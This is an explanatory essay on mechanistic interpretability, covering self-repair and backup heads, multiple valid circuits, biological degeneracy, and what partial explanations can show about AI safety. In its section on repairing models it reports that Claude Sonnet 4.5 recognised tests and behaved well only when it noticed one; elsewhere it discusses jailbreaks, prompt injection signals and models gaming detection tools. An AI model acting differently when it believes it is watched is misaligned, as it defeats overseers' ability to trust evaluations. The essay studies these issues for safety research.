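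## When several explanations fit the same system

Experiments that silenced neurons in language models gave results that fitted two explanations of how the models do arithmetic, one based on a collection of separate rules and the other on representing numbers along a helix. Further experiments might decide between them, but some researchers suspect that a network can have several mechanisms that all pass the usual tests. In that case, a short and a long account of a system's procedure could both be right.

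### How a backup hides from ablation

The shop assistant can give the total for a coffee and a bun either from memory or by adding the two prices, so she could lose either ability and still give the right answer. An observer who tested the loss of only one ability at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The table gives the percentage of right answers from an imaginary system when researchers remove one or both of two parts, A and B.

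| Parts removed | Either part is enough | Neither part is used | Both parts are needed | Each part does half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| A and B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If researchers remove only one part at a time, they can't tell a system in which two parts back each other up from a system that uses neither part. When a system needs both parts, the same method makes each one look responsible for the whole performance.

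Testing combinations soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 17 million groups of four. If any one of four heads could do a job on its own, researchers would see no effect until they removed all four at once.

### Backup heads in language models

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found that three attention heads, which they called name movers, did most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads acted as backups and copied the name instead.

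*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect. The intact model favoured the right name by a margin of 2.57, or odds of about 13 to 1. Without the three name movers, the margin fell only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, because the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

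Gong and colleagues find backups by comparing how much each head matters before and after they remove the name movers. Their method ranks a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method they tried that examines only the intact model. They also prove that measuring single parts of an intact model can give identical results for an irrelevant part and a completely dormant backup. Their method needs only a few hundred runs of the model instead of millions, but researchers must already know which parts to remove.

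Larger models compensate for removed parts too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a model with seven billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more as a result. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was removed, these two changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

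The pattern is less consistent in ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models and found that the repair was incomplete, that it varied greatly from one word to the next, and that a model sometimes did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from any backup. Before a language model scores the possible next words, it rescales its internal activity to a standard size. Suppose this activity has a strength of 3 in the direction of the right answer and 4 in a direction at right angles to it. Its overall size is 5, so the right answer scores 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 1 to the answer leaves 2, and the overall size falls to about 4.47. The new score is about 0.45, instead of the 0.4 it would have been if the model still divided by 5. Rescaling has therefore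 made up nearly a quarter of the loss, although no other part of the model has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 per cent of the repair.

Networks can also have several parts that do the same job all the time. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in a text, so if the text contains "Aunt Sally", it predicts "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers trained on a task of this kind developed several induction heads whose effects added up, although one was enough for the task. We might expect this because training adjusts every weight in whichever direction reduces the error, and nothing makes it stop once one head can do the job.

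### Why networks repair themselves

Backup heads seem wasteful, since nobody removes heads from a model in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too much on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They suggested that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would make backups useful, but they had no direct evidence for this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover increased when researchers trained a model further on the name task, but it also only guesses at the reason.

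Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is no reserve. On their account, a later part of the network responds to an earlier one in the same way whether or not anyone has damaged the network:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier part's signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the later part contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 at half strength and 1 at zero. Someone who compared only the intact model with zero strength would see the later part go from counting against the answer to counting towards it, and might conclude that a backup had switched on.

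Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the earlier signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. Straight lines fitted to the parts' contributions at three signal strengths also predicted their contributions at strengths in between fairly well. A backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend.

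The measurements on GPT-2 small partly support Ahmad and colleagues' account. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed anything, and their contribution rose gradually as more name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied one task, and they chose parts whose outputs were associated with words such as "true" and "false". If their account holds more widely, a short rule would explain much of what looks like a collection of backup mechanisms.

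*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer just added, even when nobody has interfered with the model. Removing a layer would then also remove the need for the correction. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern.

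### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

A mechanism with backups is hard to find, but it could still have only one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests of an explanation rule out all but one. They trained networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation.

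The study used the same two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then work out what its units do. In a single XOR network, 85 different circuits gave perfect answers, and they had 45,543 possible interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

One circuit can have many interpretations because the interpreter has to choose which levels of activity count as "on". Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes "at least one input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.2, and "both inputs are 1" if it is 0.7. Either description is acceptable if the rest of the circuit fits it.

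The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. More than one algorithm may be a candidate. For example, a network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

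Larger networks had more explanations. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits also pass the tests in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in trained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

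These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single unimportant connection count as two. But many of the 45,543 interpretations assign different logical operations to the same unit, and researchers who have found only one interpretation can't assume it is the only one that works.

### Many ways to drive a crab's stomach

Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures do the same job. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from redundancy, in which the parts that do the same job are identical, like a car's tyre and its matching spare. In one example of degeneracy, mice bred without myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, can exercise normally, partly because their hearts grow more small blood vessels.

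The best-known case in neuroscience is a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire in a regular order, and researchers had often assumed that this rhythm required connection strengths close to particular values. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the cells' properties and connection strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2.2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different connection strengths.

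A list of one animal's connection strengths would therefore be a poor general explanation of the rhythm. But the rhythm does depend on how the strengths and the cells' properties fit together, since nearly 98 per cent of the versions failed. Prinz and colleagues didn't find a short rule that picks out the versions that work.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out that simulating each circuit in a single condition can't show whether circuits that behave alike will still do so when disturbed. In 2012, Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues tested this in real animals by warming the circuit in different crabs. The rhythms were similar at moderate temperatures but broke down in different ways when it got too hot.

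In 2021, Powell and colleagues compared two circuits that generate nearly the same chewing rhythm in crabs by different means. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, although it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both circuits. Signals from a sensory neuron affected the two rhythms similarly, although the signals travelled through different connections in each circuit. A disturbance can therefore reveal that two mechanisms differ, but similar responses to one disturbance don't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

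### A processor with a known explanation

In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether such experiments would lead researchers to the right explanation, if there were one, by trying the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and removed the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time.

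Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the three games started, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Each of those 385 does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that some of the games needed and others did not. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong.

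Jonas and Kording tried other methods, such as analysing which transistors were active together. These revealed real patterns, including the influence of the processor's clock, but did not show how the processor carries out a program. Engineers explain the processor in terms of an adder, small stores for numbers and a unit that decodes instructions. Their explanation is better than one based on games because it predicts what the processor will do with a program it has never run.

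The experiments on the processor missed a good explanation, whereas Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that passed the tests for the XOR network. Engineers had also designed the processor as parts with separate jobs, so brains and trained networks may be harder to explain.

### Whether stricter tests would help

One response is to test explanations more strictly, for example by requiring a circuit that gives the right answers by itself to also react to damage as the whole network does. Gong and colleagues measured how far circuits for the name task differed from the full model in their reaction to losing the name movers. The main circuit differed by 0.47, and adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24. The stricter test ruled out the simplest circuit in favor of a longer explanation.

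Researchers also have to agree on how to remove a part. They can set its activity to zero or replace it with the part's activity on another input, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Ahmad and colleagues' account could explain this, since each method leaves a different amount of signal behind.

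Even a thorough test can give different answers for networks trained on the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers tested every set of internal units in each network to find the smallest one that carried the answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in 19, and four in one. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if every network could develop its own procedure for the same task. But different numbers of units don't necessarily mean different procedures, as the experiments on modular addition showed.

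### Whether the explanations agree at a higher level

Another response is to look for a more general description that covers all the variants, as McCracken and colleagues did for the Clock and the Pizza. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes this approach to circuits in language models, as its title suggests. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether the different circuits it found were interchangeable and concluded they were not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tries to define precisely when two models share an interpretation.

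The crab experiments suggest that the right level of explanation depends on its purpose. A description of the neurons' firing order covers every animal with a normal rhythm, but it doesn't predict what the hormone will do, because that depends on which of the two circuits is producing the rhythm. A higher-level explanation is therefore shorter but holds under fewer conditions.

### Several true descriptions

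Accepting more than one explanation may also be reasonable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. The two ways of stating XOR are logically equivalent, so both describe the task correctly. They conflict only as claims about which units carry out the steps, because they can then predict different results when a researcher changes a unit.

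A trained network has one complete causal description, the list of its weights and the rules for using them. Researchers want something shorter, and different summaries leave out different things. For the network in which either part is enough to produce the answer, "A produces the answer" may be a true account of what normally happens. "A produces the answer, and B does so if A fails" is also true, and is longer because it also covers one kind of damage. Two people can therefore compare the lengths of their explanations only if they first agree on which cases an explanation has to cover.

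## What follows for understanding and vouching for AI systems

Someone who vouches for an AI system may want an explanation so they can predict what it will do in a new case, repair a fault, or rule out a hidden failure. If the system is a large collection of overlapping rules, an explanation that leaves most of them out can still help with prediction and repair, but it is much less useful for ruling out hidden failures.

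### Predicting and repairing

Anyone who knows the shop assistant's job can predict most of her answers without knowing what she remembers. To predict her mistakes, they need to know only the part of her memory relevant to the order. If the price of coffee has changed, for example, they need to know the totals she remembers for orders that include coffee.

It is hard to know which rules will apply to a new case. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, a mathematician asked whether researchers might explain every small region of a model's inputs without ever finding one explanation that covers them all. This could happen if the model is a collection of overlapping rules. Researchers would have to work out which region a new input belonged to before they could predict what the model would do, and they would be least sure about inputs unlike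 any they had studied.

Repair leaves more room for error, because engineers can make a change and test whether it worked. But they may have to find several rules that produce the same fault. In the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied, several rules supported each right answer, and several could support a wrong answer in the same way.

Engineers can sometimes fix a problem while understanding very little of it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests measured how often the model behaved in harmful or dishonest ways that its developers did not intend, and the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal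 activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. However, the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so a rate that stayed at zero would not have shown that the model was safe.

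### Ruling out a hidden failure

One example proves that a system can fail, but ruling out a failure requires a claim about every input the system might receive. Researchers therefore need either a complete explanation of the system or a limit on what the unexplained part can do.

Suppose a model approves payments, and researchers find a circuit that makes the same decision as the whole model in 95 per cent of a million test cases. That leaves 50,000 cases unexplained. If the model wrongly approves any invoice that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one invoice in 10,000, all 100 wrong approvals could be among those 50,000 cases. Even a circuit that matched the model 99.99 per cent of the time could miss all 100. The rarity of the phrase wouldn't offer much protection, since a fraudster who discovered it could put it in every invoice.

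Researchers often mean something else by 95 per cent, namely that a circuit accounts for that share of the margin by which the model favours the right answer. Suppose the circuit always contributes 3.8 to the margin and the rest of the network adds an average of 0.2. The decision is safe only if the rest never contributes less than −3.8. If the rest consists of 1,000 parts, each of which can shift the margin by at most 0.01 in either direction, there are two ways to estimate their combined effect:

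- If the parts vary independently, their total will typically stay within about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3, of its average.
- If they all push against the right answer at once, they contribute −10 and reverse the decision.

To rule out the failure, researchers would have to show that the parts they had hoped to ignore can't combine to cause it, which requires understanding those parts.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate some small transformers were at picking the largest of several numbers. Running every possible input would settle the question, but it takes too long for all but the smallest tasks. An explanation of how the network works can make the proof shorter. They found that more faithful explanations let them guarantee higher accuracy. The main obstacle was that small errors added up and had no pattern a proof could use.

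Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without explaining how the system works. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. This holds whether the system uses a clean procedure or a large collection of learned rules. But the limit applies only to cases like those in the test, so it offers no assurance if an attacker looks for unusual inputs or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

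### What interpretability researchers should aim for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that interpretability will make some of these guarantees possible. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared the goal to a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

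Much of Amodei's optimism came from sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature ideally stands for something people can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list was at most about 3 per cent complete. A scan that usually finds problems could work with an incomplete list. But Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. That would require a list much closer to complete.

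In his essay, Gao argues for trying to understand networks completely. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

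Gao acknowledges that complete understanding might be impossible. He writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so they use weaker measures and try to move gradually to stronger ones. They are still far from understanding even tiny networks. In January 2026, a post called *AlgZoo* presented a set of models with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody had interpreted.

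One commenter on Gao's essay objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Gao might reply that a person need only answer one question at a time, looking up the relevant details. But the commenter argued that hidden structure elsewhere in the model can make even one answer wrong, so being certain of it would still take a complete account. If researchers settle for well-supported answers instead, their aim is no longer clearly different from that of people who study models for practical purposes. The commenter seems right about certainty, but a more thorough explanation could still rule out more failures.

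*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and they think AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits. They say mechanistic interpretability appeals to "neats", an old name in AI for researchers who prefer tidy theories, as opposed to "scruffies".

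The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily grasp might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that so short an explanation probably doesn't exist, because it would suggest that the model itself could be much smaller. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the general claim, but the argument is much stronger for a model that has learned millions of unrelated facts.

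Hendrycks and Hiscott add that any summary leaves out unusual cases, where the dangers often lie. This is a good reason not to rely on a partial explanation to rule out a failure. The same caution applies equally to the large-scale approach they recommend, since a description of broad patterns also leaves out unusual cases.

They also point to a disappointing record. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relied on gave almost the same results after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that carried out one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

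DeepMind's team worked towards complete reverse engineering before it changed course. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how closely the features they found could reproduce a network's activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the remaining error shows no sign of going away, and that the team didn't know what a smaller error would let anyone do. The team now starts with a practical problem, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It still regards complete reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but wants to judge it by results on such problems.

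A practical test can usefully measure whether a method finds a particular kind of fault, but not how many other kinds remain. Another commenter on Gao's essay warned that if developers keep changing a model until their tool stops detecting a problem, the problem may remain in a form the tool can't detect. The commenter thought deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this.

Later replies have mostly tried to combine the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, argues that each side is partly right and agrees with DeepMind's team that research should be tied to how models behave. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that some features from sparse autoencoders mean nothing to people. It suggests researchers may need a different way of dividing up a network's activity, or tools that let people question and edit a model in ordinary language.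 It also warns that models' own explanations of their reasoning are unreliable, so any answers from such tools would need to be checked against the model's internal mechanism.

### Whether networks have to be untidy

These arguments mostly take trained networks as they are. But a network's untidiness may come partly from how people train it, in which case another training method could produce a network that is easier to explain.

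In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a point and giving its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. Over many rounds, this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make a second network with the same layout draw the same skull.

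The two pictures were nearly identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth without altering the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues called this a fractured, entangled representation, because the network scattered information that belonged together and mixed information that should have been separate.

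The result means that an untidy network doesn't prove that its task is untidy. It doesn't establish that language models have the same fault, which Kumar and colleagues proposed only as a hypothesis. They studied a handful of small networks, each trained to produce one image, and training on a single image does little to make a network represent the mouth separately from the eyes. Also, nobody knows how to breed a language model the way Picbreeder's visitors bred pictures.

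Later in 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models tidier by removing most of their connections. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron influences many others. The team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. Later in the network, an attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy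 its type.

Another circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. The short explanation of the circuit thus revealed a failure that people might not have thought to test for.

The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences about Mary and John uses over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. According to Gao, the new circuits do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, since his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. He also reports that random neurons from the sparse models are much harder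 to interpret than those in the circuits, so even these models are far from fully explained.

For a network of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger network can recover some of the lost ability. However, Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. DeepMind's team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough to use on leading models.

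Gao proposes building an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next step. Understanding it might reveal patterns that make the next model easier to explain. Developers could also train a small sparse model to match part of an existing one, so that they spend the extra resources only on the behaviour they most need to understand.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use knowledge of a network's internals to steer what the network learns during training. The company calls this intentional design. It could produce cleaner mechanisms without removing most of the connections. But the network could also learn to score well on the measuring tool without becoming any simpler, a risk the commenter on Gao's essay described.

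### A shared workspace in large models

A large model could also have an orderly higher-level structure even if most of its circuits are untidy. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to have found such a structure in Claude. They took the idea from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and share a small amount of information through a common workspace.

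They looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. If h is the model's activity at some layer and h_final is its activity at the last layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J measures how a slight change at the earlier layer affects the last layer, at the current word and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying the earlier layer's activity, h, by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would generally make the model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activity made up of a few such words the J-space.

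When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that required a similar unspoken step, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

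The same exchange could also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave, as one would expect if many circuits read from a common store. But exchanges were unreliable, succeeding in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

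Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. The table shows what happened when the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
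| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | yes | yes |

The J-space usually holds about 25 words at once, many of them related, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its contents, the model could still write fluently and classify text, but it failed almost all the questions that needed an unspoken step. This suggests that the model has a small, shared store alongside much more specialised processing. That processing may well consist of overlapping rules like those other researchers have found in how models do arithmetic.

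Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the evidence for a store of this kind was overwhelming, though he was less sure of its detailed properties. He and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B. They confirmed the main claims but could not replicate the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

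They also found that swapping the final answer worked better in Qwen than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy. If a model represents "Paris" as something like "France" plus "capital city", swapping "France" also changes part of the answer, so the experiment no longer shows that the model reasoned in steps. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

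Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, welcomed the finding in the same commentary but noted important differences. In the brain, signals keep circulating to sustain what is in the workspace, which largely doesn't happen in a transformer. The writer Erik Hoel was more critical, and in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objects that an older and simpler method already reveals much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. His point about consciousness doesn't affect the evidence that exchanging words in the J-space changes the model's answers. If a simpler method finds the same structure, the structure is also less likely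 to be an artefact of the new method.

People who check models can use the J-space to spot possible problems. When Claude read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared there even when the model didn't mention them in its answer. Nanda expects the method to suggest explanations that investigators hadn't considered, but also to raise false alarms and miss things. The method reveals some of the concepts a model is using but doesn't show how the model computes them.

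Finding nothing worrying in a model's J-space doesn't rule out a problem with the model. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude continued passages of text and broke the lines at about the right column, which required it to track the length of each line. Yet no number appeared in the J-space until the researchers asked a question that depended on one.
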